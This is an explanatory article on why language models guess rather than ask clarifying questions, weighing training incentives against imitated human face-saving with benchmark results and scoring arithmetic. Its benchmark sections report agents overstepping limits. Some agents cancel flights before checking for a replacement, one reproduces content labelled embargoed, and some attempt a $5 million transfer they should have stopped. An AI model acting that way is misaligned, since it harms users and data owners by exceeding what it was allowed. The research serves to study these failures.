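# Why AI models guess instead of asking: training incentives or imitated human face-saving

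## What are the two explanations for why AI models guess instead of asking?

Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often receive underspecified requests, which leave out something the model needs to do the job correctly or have several reasonable readings. A clarifying question would often settle the matter quickly. Models can ask such questions but seldom do, and usually pick a reading and carry on. The incentive explanation is that developers train and compare models using scores that tend to favour answers over questions. The competing imitation explanation is that models learn from human writing, in which people often answer without asking, sometimes because a question would make them look ignorant.

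Take an agent, meaning a model that can operate software as well as write text, with access to a company's customer database. Its user types "clean up the old customer records". To clean up could mean to delete, to archive, to merge duplicates or to correct misspelt addresses. "Old" could refer to the age of the account or to the date of the last order. The agent might respond in any of these ways:

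| Response | What the agent does | Where that leaves the user |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | Deletes every customer with no order in two years and reports that the job is finished | Perhaps satisfied, perhaps missing records that the accountant needs |
| Abstention | Replies that the instruction is too unclear to carry out, and stops | With all the data and none of the work |
| Clarifying question | Asks whether to delete or archive, and whether "old" means no order in two years | One short reply away from the right result |

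Tests of real agents include similar requests. In one case from *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026), a user in a hurry asks the agent to clean up a folder of exported data and remove the large files. Some large files in such a folder are disposable caches, but others may be account backups, and an agent that assumes large files are safe to delete will destroy them. In *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write code, the most common failure in single-turn tests is a silent assumption, for example that "clean up" always means dropna, a command that discards data with missing values. The benchmark also records agents that ask "Can you provide more details?" without naming the detail they lack, so the user doesn't know what to add. Others state an assumption ("I will assume the data is sorted") and proceed, which is still a guess, but one the user can see.

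Abstaining and asking look alike to a safety engineer, and some studies count them together. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent as abstaining if it either refuses or requests clarification. This suits a study of whether agents hold back from irreversible actions. In one example, agents are told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. They cancel first, then discover that no suitable seat exists, leaving the user without a flight. A refusal or a question would have prevented this equally well.

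The difference between refusing to answer and asking for the missing information matters when explaining why models guess, partly because asking concedes that the speaker lacks something, while refusing can leave the speaker's authority intact. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) therefore sorts responses into direct answers, refusals and clarifying questions, and finds that direct answers dominate even when the same models can recognise the ambiguity on request.

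### Where the habit could enter

Developers build a model in stages, and a habit of not asking could start at any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus of books, news articles, code and forum threads. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares the resulting base model to a very sophisticated autocomplete engine. A base model can already serve as a crude assistant if someone lays out a document as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and has the model fill in the assistant's next line. Nobody has scored the model's responses at this stage, so whether it writes an answer or a question depends on which one the corpus has made more likely.

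The following methods are all part of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses. If nearly all the examples answer straight away, the model will learn to do so too. In preference optimization, raters compare responses to the same request, and training makes the preferred ones more likely and the rejected ones less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model tries responses or actions, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score might come from a program that runs the model's code and checks the output. The last two methods overlap, because developers often use reinforcement learning to do preference optimization, with scores from a second model that predicts the raters' verdicts.

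Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning train the model to imitate existing text, while preference optimization and reinforcement learning train it to produce responses that are judged better.

### Not asking as the policy that scores best

According to the incentive explanation, models rarely ask questions because answering immediately scores best under the rewards and benchmarks that developers use. This explanation does not require a human-like motive. Training strengthens behavior that scores well, so if questions keep scoring below answers, the model asks fewer of them. If the explanation is right, the model should begin to ask if developers changed only the scoring, so that a well-placed question scored higher than a blind guess.

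Most researchers who study clarifying questions directly favor the training explanation, and most of them blame preference data. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, explain that raters usually see the conversation so far and rank several candidates for the model's next turn. A question is valuable because of the answer it makes possible one exchange later, which the rater never sees. A complete reply based on a presumption therefore looks better than a question, which hasn't yet helped the user. In their example, a query mentions football, and both GPT-4 and Gemini assume one meaning of the word without saying so.

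*CollabLLM* (2025) gives an example in which the higher-scoring response depends on how many future turns the reward counts. A user wants to tokenize a text file (split it into words or similar units) but doesn't say which tool to use or how to prepare the text. One response converts everything to lower case and removes common words, neither of which the user requested. The other asks a question first. The response that assumed scored higher on helpfulness because it looked more complete. Both scored zero on task success, since the first solution was wrong and the question had delayed a solution. Adding credit for efficiency and engagement put the question slightly ahead, and counting the next two or three turns put it well ahead. The researchers chose an example that suits their method, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

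Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, make a parallel argument about benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Most popular benchmarks use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know" or a request for more context. Even a poor guess therefore has a higher expected score than either of those responses. Benchmarks influence training indirectly, because developers watch the scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. The paper is mainly about hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, and mentions clarifying questions only as one of several responses that score zero. But its opening example fits both subjects. When the researchers asked three popular models what the letters PGGB stand for, each gave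 a different wrong expansion and none asked for context.

Researchers differ in how firmly they hold the incentive explanation. Zhang and colleagues "speculate" that it is right. Su and Cardie argue that models learn to hide their awareness of ambiguity when showing it doesn't earn a high reward, but their experiments compare finished models and never vary the reward, so this is an interpretation of the gap they found. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) come closer to testing the explanation in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They trained a model with supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimization, and the damage to its human-like ways of checking understanding came during the preference stage.

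### Not asking as copied behaviour

According to the imitation explanation, models seldom ask because they copy how people behave in the training text. If so, the habit would exist without any reward for it, and a base model with no preference optimization or reinforcement learning would still mostly answer when given a dialogue to complete.

The imitation explanation has two versions, and the arguments about them differ. The frequency version says only that models rarely ask clarifying questions because such questions are rare in their training data. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) proposed it in *CLAM* after finding that GPT-3 models, by default, hardly ever asked users what an ambiguous trivia question meant, even though they could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones when given a few labelled examples. They conjectured that few dialogues with clarifying questions appear in the pretraining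 or fine-tuning data, and left the conjecture for others to investigate. Because it includes fine-tuning data, the conjecture covers example responses that developers commissioned as well as text from the web, both of which the model learns to copy without anyone scoring its answers.

In the frequency version, clarifying questions may be rare in text for reasons that have nothing to do with embarrassment. The writer of an encyclopedia article, for example, has nobody to ask. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), which compares people with models, reports that people do not commonly ask when language is ambiguous. In most of these cases, the speaker seemed to have left the ambiguity on purpose to keep the conversation efficient. When people did ask, they mostly acted first and then checked that they had done the right thing. A model that learned from such people would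 often guess, even though they were not hiding confusion.

The face-saving version makes the stronger claim that the model has learned to enact a persona, a character with traits partly drawn from people in the training text, and that one of those traits is avoiding the appearance of incompetence. Face, a concept from the sociologist Erving Goffman, is the public image a person wants others to hold of them, and face-saving is behaviour that protects it. For example, a new employee told to "clean up the old customer records" may guess because a question would reveal that she does not know the procedure. Human writing contains many people like her. This version requires only that the model write like someone who feels embarrassment, not that it feel embarrassment itself.

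Support for the face-saving explanation comes mainly from general work on personas. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, who keeps human-like traits. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas, janus and Shanahan, and say they are unsure how complete an account it gives. For this to explain why models don't ask clarifying questions, the Assistant must have inherited face-saving in particular, and that trait, rather than the rarity of questions, must be what keeps it from asking. One objection is that competent people often ask many questions. As Shaikh and colleagues point out, a health professional who sees a sign of risk will ask clarifying questions to assess it, and careful questioning is part of good teaching. A model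 that imitated such a professional would ask more than current models do.

Face-saving can protect the user's face or the model's own. *ELEPHANT* (2025) uses Goffman's concept to study sycophancy, where the model protects the *user's* face, for instance by agreeing too readily or avoiding conflict. A model might also skip a clarifying question out of tact rather than to hide ignorance, since the question can imply that the user expressed themselves badly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, addresses the speaker's own face. The refusals rarely included apology or empathy but often included disapproval and advice on how to behave, which the study interprets as models maintaining their own standing as authorities. However, this finding concerns moral standing rather than the appearance of competence.

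The frequency version and the face-saving version are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. If people ask fewer questions in settings where asking would embarrass them, a model that accurately copied how often questions occur in each kind of setting would also ask fewer there, even if it had no face-saving trait. Evidence for a face-saving persona therefore has to show more, such as the same reluctance in situations the training text hardly covers, or a change in how often the model asks when the persona changes but the task stays the same.

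Confident errors in a base model are weak evidence for either explanation. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that pretraining produces false statements even when the training text contains no errors and many admissions of ignorance. Facts that appear only once in that text, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern the model could learn. A base model can therefore state a wrong birthday confidently without having learned to do so from people who bluff.

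The incentive and imitation explanations can both be true, since a model could learn to guess from human text and raters could then reinforce the habit. The choice of remedy depends on how much each contributes. If scoring is the main cause, developers should change what they reward, for example by rating a clarifying question on the conversation that follows it. They need different example dialogues or a different character for the assistant if the main cause is imitation, because a new scoring rule alone might teach the model to ask only in the situations where it was scored.

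## Do models notice that information is missing and still not ask?

Rewards and imitated habits are useful explanations mainly if models guess even when they detect that information is missing. A model that finds only one meaning in "clean up the old customer records" has nothing to ask about, and its developers would first need to improve its ability to recognize ambiguity.

Su and Cardie published a direct test in May 2026. They randomly drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of short factual questions. AmbigQA's annotators had marked 575 of the 1,000 as ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. The annotators also rewrote each ambiguous question as several specific ones, about four on average.

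Ten models answered the questions. In a separate run, the same models had to judge whether each question was ambiguous and, if so, list its possible interpretations. Su and Cardie then used another model, GPT-5 nano, to record whether each response from the first run contained an answer, a refusal, a clarifying question or more than one of these.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
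|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
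| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Eight of the ten models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. But when asked to respond to the same questions, seven of the ten answered more than 95% of the time. Even Qwen2.5 7B, which answered least often, answered 86% of them. The models almost never refused. GPT-4.1, for example, labelled about 434 of the 575 questions ambiguous but asked for clarification on only about two.

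Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing", but "knowing" is too strong for several of the models, which called clear questions ambiguous nearly as often as ambiguous ones. Qwen2.5 14B did so for 68% of the clear questions and 70% of the ambiguous ones, so its answers barely distinguished the two. The gap between those rates measures recognition better than the rate for ambiguous questions alone, and it never exceeds 25 points. The instructions probably encouraged false alarms, because they counted a question as ambiguous if, among other things, it "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which can be said of almost any question. GPT-4.1 even called about half of the annotators' specific rewrites ambiguous. Still, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had a gap of about 24 points, which is far more recognition than their asking rates suggest.

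The format of the answering test also matters. Su and Cardie told the models to answer each question directly, with no earlier conversation and nobody to reply if they asked something. A person taking a quiz wouldn't ask which Annie was meant either. The low rates show that recognizing that information is missing isn't enough to make a model ask when the format calls for an answer. They are weaker evidence about ordinary chats, and weaker still about agents working with a user who can answer.

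The comparison also doesn't prove that the models noticed the ambiguity *while answering*, because the judging prompt told them to look for it. Without that prompt, a model may never check, much as a fluent reader skims past a double meaning they would spot if asked. Both explanations are consistent with this. Training that rewards only answers gives a model little practice at looking for gaps, and so does text in which people rarely ask what a question means. Missed ambiguity is therefore less of a separate cause than it first appears, since a model may miss things it never learned to look for.

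The data also has problems. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and it isn't entirely clear which Claude versions were tested, because the main text lists Claude 3.5 and an appendix table lists Claude 4.5. The labels, which GPT-5 nano assigned, are also inconsistent. They show GPT-4.1 answering 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, asking a clarifying question in 0.3% of cases and never refusing. By the definitions, at least 99% of its responses should then be answers and nothing else, but only 91.7% were labeled that way. Even if every unexplained response contained a clarifying question, GPT-4.1 would have asked one in at most about 8% of cases.

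### Why supporting passages made models ask even less

Su and Cardie repeated the experiment with Wikipedia passages about the topic added to the prompt, roughly as a search tool would supply them to a chatbot. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. But no model asked for clarification on ambiguous questions more often than before, and most asked less. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%.

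Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the mere presence of passages as a sign that the question has an answer, without reading them for alternatives, even though a page that mentions three films of *Annie* should make the ambiguity easier to see. The judging test supports this for some models. When given passages, GPT-4o was more likely to call a question clear, whether or not it was. It recognised 62% of the ambiguous questions, down from 80% without passages, and correctly judged 64% of the clear ones to be clear, up from 38%.

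This can't be the full explanation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the opposite effect. With passages, its recognition of ambiguous questions rose from 55% to 64%, but its clarifying questions fell from about 13 to about two. The counts are tiny, but they suggest that passages can suppress asking without hiding the ambiguity. The model may have learned to treat a passage followed by a question as a reading exercise, where the answer is in the text and nobody expects a question back. It could have learned this through either rewards or imitation.

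Models also notice different kinds of ambiguity than people do. Su and Cardie compared the reasons models and humans gave for calling a question ambiguous. Models too often cited several people or things sharing a name and too rarely cited scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. Instructions to agents often leave scope open ("the old records", "the large files"), so agents may well sometimes fail to ask because they haven't noticed the ambiguity.

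### Agents that see the problem and carry on

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) separates two kinds of doubt that a single confidence score combines. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because the shop has hundreds of similar shirts, or because the user gave no size or colour. Only the missing size or colour calls for a question. Matsnev had agents report two numbers at every step: their confidence in the next action, and their uncertainty about the request, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing). Whenever uncertainty about the request reached a set threshold, the software replaced the agent's action with a clarifying question.

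The agents worked in a simulated online shop and a simulated household, and half of the tasks lacked something they needed. Matsnev scored them with F1, which combines precision (of the tasks where the agent asked, the share that were really underspecified) and recall (of the underspecified tasks, the share where it asked):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

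An agent that asked on every task would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. Averaged over five models, including GPT-5.1, separate reporting raised F1 on the household tasks by 73% compared with a prompt that elicited one confidence number. It also scored 36% higher than a variant in which the agent could see its earlier confidence reports. The models were not retrained, so they could already make better judgements about when to ask than they did with the simpler prompts. However, the new prompt directed the models' attention to gaps in the request, as Su and Cardie's judging test did. Part of the gain may come from searching more carefully for gaps, and part from the rule that the agent must ask once it finds one.

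The *AgentAbstain* benchmark tests whether agents hold back only when they should. Liu and colleagues wrote 263 tasks that an agent should complete and paired each with a near-identical version in which one change makes going ahead wrong. An agent that always held back or always went ahead would fail half the tasks. On average, 17 models completed 80.6% of the original tasks and correctly held back on 59.1% of the changed versions.

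When the twin omitted a required detail, models that had managed the original held back 37% to 76% of the time, depending on the model. When the twin made the instruction ambiguous, they held back 22% to 67% of the time. These rates are far higher than any in Su and Cardie's test, but they include refusals, so they are only an upper limit on how often models asked. Models also recognised missing or broken tools more easily than missing or contradictory information.

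Some problems appear only after the agent has started work. In one task, the user asks for a briefing based on an approved 2024 policy document. The file's own data give the version as 2024, but the official registry lists 2025. In 74% of failures on tasks where the warning appears midway, the agent had already received the warning in a tool's output and continued anyway. An agent can overlook a line in a long output, so receiving a warning doesn't prove that it noticed the problem. But Liu and colleagues also describe agents that mention a problem and then proceed anyway, which missed information cannot explain. GPT-5.4, for instance, repeated a label reading "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content.

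### Agents that do ask

Data from agents in daily use are more favourable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 interactive sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It found that Claude asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

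The figure of 16.4% is not comparable with Su and Cardie's rates. Their denominator was ambiguous questions, whereas Anthropic's is all turns at a given level of complexity, including those in which nothing was unclear. It therefore can't show how often Claude asked when it needed to. The questions were also of several kinds. Across a large sample of turns, Claude classified its own reasons for stopping, and the most common were these:

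| Reason Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

If those shares held for the hardest goals, Claude would have asked about a vague request in roughly 2% of turns, or roughly 8% if offering a choice of approaches also counts. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops to ask. One such feature is Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan for the user to edit and approve before starting.

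Even so, the data show that language models can ask questions in the middle of a job, and Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to do so. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the company puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing instead of assuming. It also trains Claude on a constitution, a document that describes the character and values Claude should have, which also favours asking for clarification over acting on assumptions. Anthropic therefore changed both the reward and the character, and it reports no comparison with a version of Claude that received only one of these changes, so its results fit the incentive and imitation explanations equally well.

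### When nobody is there to reply

Developers often build models into automated processes where no one will read a question. If a model sorting incoming emails overnight asked one, the question would halt the work or end up in a field meant for the result. Not asking is the right policy there, whatever the model learned from rewards or from people.

Agents often work with no person available to answer a question. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Involvement was lower for complex tasks, at 67% of tool calls, than for very simple ones, at 87%. These figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes reported a person where there was none. The person might also have only written a message that the agent was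 checking, without being available to answer questions.

A model usually has to infer from the prompt whether anyone is present. A bare trivia question about *Annie*, with no greeting or history, looks more like part of an automated test than a question from someone who wants the answer. Su and Cardie didn't vary whether a user seemed to be present, so in some cases their models may have failed to ask because they reasonably inferred that no one would reply. Matsnev's agents had an explicit option to request clarification, which at least indicated that asking was allowed. An experiment that kept the request the same and changed only whether a user was waiting would measure this effect directly.

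### When the developer has told the model to proceed

Some models guess because their developers want them to. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells the model to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The model should first try to fill the gap itself, from the conversation, from files or from a web search. If the doubt remains but a mistake would be cheap, it should usually attempt the task and state what it assumed. The examples in the version of 27 October 2025 show how finely OpenAI draws the line:

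| Request | Response OpenAI approves | Response OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Name some popular colleges in Rochester | Lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and invites a correction if the user meant another Rochester | Asks which Rochester |
| Who is on the Giants' roster? | Asks which Giants, unless earlier conversations reveal the user's team | Gives the San Francisco baseball team's roster without any clue that the user wants it |
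| Help write a Valentine's card to a husband | Asks about the tone and any shared memories | Writes a generic card |
| Translate this Python code and output only JavaScript | Translates it, with a comment naming the environment it assumed | Asks where the code will run |
| Unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails | Offers to show a list first, and to archive instead of deleting | Starts unsubscribing and deleting |

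The request for JavaScript falls under a separate rule. OpenAI encourages clarifying questions only in interactive settings, where a person is reading. If a program will use the output, the model should proceed despite some ambiguity. Developers can change this default, for example by giving the model a tool for asking the user questions.

The Rochester example makes Su and Cardie's results harder to interpret. AmbigQA marks this sort of question as ambiguous, but OpenAI counts asking as the mistake. A model that followed OpenAI's rule perfectly would recognise the ambiguity when asked to judge it and still answer, but it would mention the other Rochester and so would not be hiding anything. Su and Cardie's scheme has no separate category for an answer with a stated assumption. GPT-5 nano was told to count only an explicit question or request as clarification, so some of the "direct answers"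 may have stated their assumptions.

We can't conclude that OpenAI's rules caused the silence. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully follow the rules, and the Claude and Qwen models in Su and Cardie's test, which other companies trained, rarely asked either. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) also announce a revision of the rules on 18 August 2026, mainly about teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do.

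For agents, OpenAI leans much further towards asking. Its list of risks includes an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. When an agent is unsure what the user wants, it should choose the option that limits irreversible damage, and it should agree with the user beforehand on what it may do, what it may spend and when it must pause. In one example, an assistant arranging a business trip to London sends a single message before booking anything, listing the flights, the hotel area and a budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections. After one reply, the agent can work alone, which avoids the constant confirmations that lead people to approve everything without reading.

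An agent that made this trade-off would hold back more often when a mistake could do lasting harm. Liu and colleagues looked for that difference and did not find it. About half of their tasks call for an action that changes something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest call only for a report. When a task contained a reason to stop, agents refused or asked in 63.0% of the cases that called for an action and 62.0% of those that called for a report, a difference that chance could easily explain. Seven of the 17 models held back less often on tasks that called for an action. Three models attempted a $5 million bank transfer in a task where they should have stopped, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account held too little money. A sensible reluctance to bother users could explain why a model doesn't ask which Rochester the user means, but not why it would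 fail to check before moving $5 million.

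## How can rewards and benchmarks make guessing pay better than asking?

Some scoring rules make guessing the best choice even when the model has good reason to doubt its guess. In the earlier example, a user asks an agent to "clean up the old customer records". Suppose the user wants the records either archived (60% likely) or deleted (40%), and the agent would carry out either instruction perfectly, so its only doubt is which one the user meant.

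Under binary grading, an agent that acts on a reading with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score, meaning its average over many such tasks, of

$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 = p$$

The agent does best by archiving, which earns 0.6 on average, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing is never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with a stranger's birthday. A model that names a random date will be right about once in 365 tries, so on average it scores higher than a model that says "I don't know", which always earns 0.

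The score for a clarifying question depends on when grading happens. If the grader marks the agent's first reply, a question earns 0, because the agent hasn't archived or deleted anything yet. If the user answers and the agent then finishes the job, the agent earns $1 - c$, where $c$ is the cost of asking: the delay, the extra computation and the user's attention. Asking beats guessing when

$$1 - c > p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad c < 1 - p$$

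In the example, asking is better if $c$ is below 0.4. Reading one question and typing "archive" would have to take away more than two fifths of the job's value for guessing to be better.

Test designers can discourage guessing by subtracting points for errors. If they want a model to answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$, they can set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. The expected score of a guess is then

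$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3, and archiving the records now earns $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$.

| Scoring rule | Guess (archive) | Abstain | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary grading, first reply only | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Binary grading, user replies and agent finishes | 0.6 | 0 | 1 − c |
| Penalty of 3 for errors, first reply only | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
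| Penalty of 3 for errors, user replies and agent finishes | −0.6 | 0 | 1 − c |

The penalty stops the agent from guessing, but if grading ends at the agent's first reply, the agent has no reason to prefer a useful question to a flat refusal. Letting the user reply before grading gives it that reason, with or without the penalty.

Real agents also fail at jobs they have understood. If the agent completes a job it understands with probability $s$, guessing earns $ps$ and asking earns $s - c$, so asking earns more only when $c$ is below $(1-p)s$. If the agent fails half the jobs it understands, the limit in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

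### Why pretraining produces errors without any bluffing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025; revised version in *Nature*, 2026) uses this arithmetic as half of its theory of why models state falsehoods. The other half is a proof that pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none.

The proof compares writing with a true-or-false quiz. Half the statements in the quiz come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be correct, and half are false statements of the same form, picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text. It marks a statement as valid if that probability is above a cutoff, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues then show that a model's error rate when it writes freely is tied to its error rate on the quiz:

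$$\text{writing errors} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{quiz errors} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $|E|$ the number of possible false ones. For birthdays the ratio is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration by how far the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cutoff differs from their real share of the training text. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities.

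So a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must also write false ones. Its error rate depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. This follows from an estimate Alan Turing devised. If a fifth of the items in a sample have turned up only once, the chance that the next item will be new is about a fifth. In the same way, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts small corrections, which for a billion training examples come to about one percentage point plus $\delta$. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

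Admissions of ignorance in the training text don't prevent a model from guessing, because they record only what the writer didn't know. A model that fits this text learns roughly how often people give a date when a birthday comes up, and it will give dates about that often, even for people whose birthdays it never saw. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict the text very badly, so pretraining moves the model away from that answer.

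The proof doesn't depend on any social norm. It would hold even if the people who wrote the training text never bluffed and were never embarrassed to ask, so a habit of guessing that comes from pretraining isn't necessarily an imitation of human face-saving.

Other errors come from the way a model represents text. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gets it right. Here too, the wrong answer doesn't come from reluctance to admit ignorance.

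### Why accuracy scores keep models guessing

Post-training could in principle remove these errors, and several techniques do reduce them. According to Kalai and colleagues, models still guess because guessing improves the scores developers care about. Their proof generalises the birthday example by showing that, whatever a model believes about the right answer, some response other than abstaining must have a chance of being marked correct, so abstaining can never be the best response.

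To see how common binary grading is, the researchers then examined ten benchmarks from well-known leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6 and one that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer.

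A pair of OpenAI models shows how much accuracy can hide. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the results were:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy alone, although it was wrong more than three times as often as GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini is far ahead when each error loses a point.

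Accuracy scores put pressure on developers, but a developer can decide to accept a lower score. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though GPT-5-mini often declined to answer, which lowered its accuracy on this test.

### How far the argument extends to clarifying questions

If the grader marks only the first reply, the proof by Kalai and colleagues applies as is to clarifying questions, because asking one earns zero, just as saying "I don't know" does. In other cases, the argument needs some revision.

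The theorem about pretraining doesn't cover ambiguous requests. It counts a response as right or wrong based only on the prompt and the response. In the 2025 preprint's example of where this fails, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Nothing in the prompt makes the answer wrong. A stranger's birthday could have appeared in the training text, but what a user means by "old customer records" may be known only to that user. The theorem explains why a model invents a birthday, but not why a model that sees two readings picks one without saying so.

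The scoring half of the theory is easier to extend to asking. Under plain accuracy, abstaining can never score higher than guessing, so encouraging abstention requires changing the scores for errors or abstentions. Asking can score higher than guessing without such a change, provided someone answers and any penalty for asking is small enough.

Error penalties alone work less well for ambiguous requests than for obscure facts, because a guess about what a user means is usually much more likely to be right than a guess about a birthday. A penalty of 1 (the value for $t = 0.5$) gives a 1-in-365 guess a clearly negative expected score. The agent that archives the records still averages $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so guessing still gives it the better score, even though 40% of its users will get the wrong result.

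Benchmarks can also discourage questions by making tasks too clear. If a request has only one sensible reading, $p$ is close to 1, and even a small penalty for asking makes guessing the better choice, however helpful the user is. Benchmark designers try to write such requests because an unclear task is a poor test of programming skill. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, excludes tasks that human annotators found underspecified. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) notes that benchmark tasks typically describe the problem in full, while most real coding sessions open with an instruction that is brief, incomplete or vague. A model that practises only on fully specified tasks learns, correctly for those tasks, that questions waste time.

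### Benchmarks with nobody to ask

SWE-bench, the source of the Verified set, is one of the most widely used tests of programming agents. Each task starts from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 public Python projects. According to *SERA* (2026), a task counts as solved when the agent's changes to the code make previously failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed.

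The agent chooses from a fixed set of actions. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) lists three for OpenHands, a common framework for running such agents: run a command, record a thought, and finish. None of these lets the agent ask the user a question. An agent could still write one in its final message, but that message wouldn't be graded. In the setup that *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) describes, when the agent calls "finish", a program extracts its changes to the code, applies them to a fresh copy and runs the tests. An agent that stopped to ask before editing anything would submit unchanged code, so the failing tests would still fail and it would score zero.

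Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives an agent even less opportunity to ask a question. It has 89 tasks, from debugging to scientific computing, each in an isolated container. According to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the standard agent acts by sending keystrokes to a terminal, and its score is the share of tasks it solves. If the agent typed a question into that terminal, the command interpreter would try to run it as a command.

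Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AM-Bench* how much credit agents lose when nobody answers their questions. They adapted 48 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and another benchmark, writing versions in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted the tasks in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory), for 20,160 runs in total. Agents could ask questions but got no reply.

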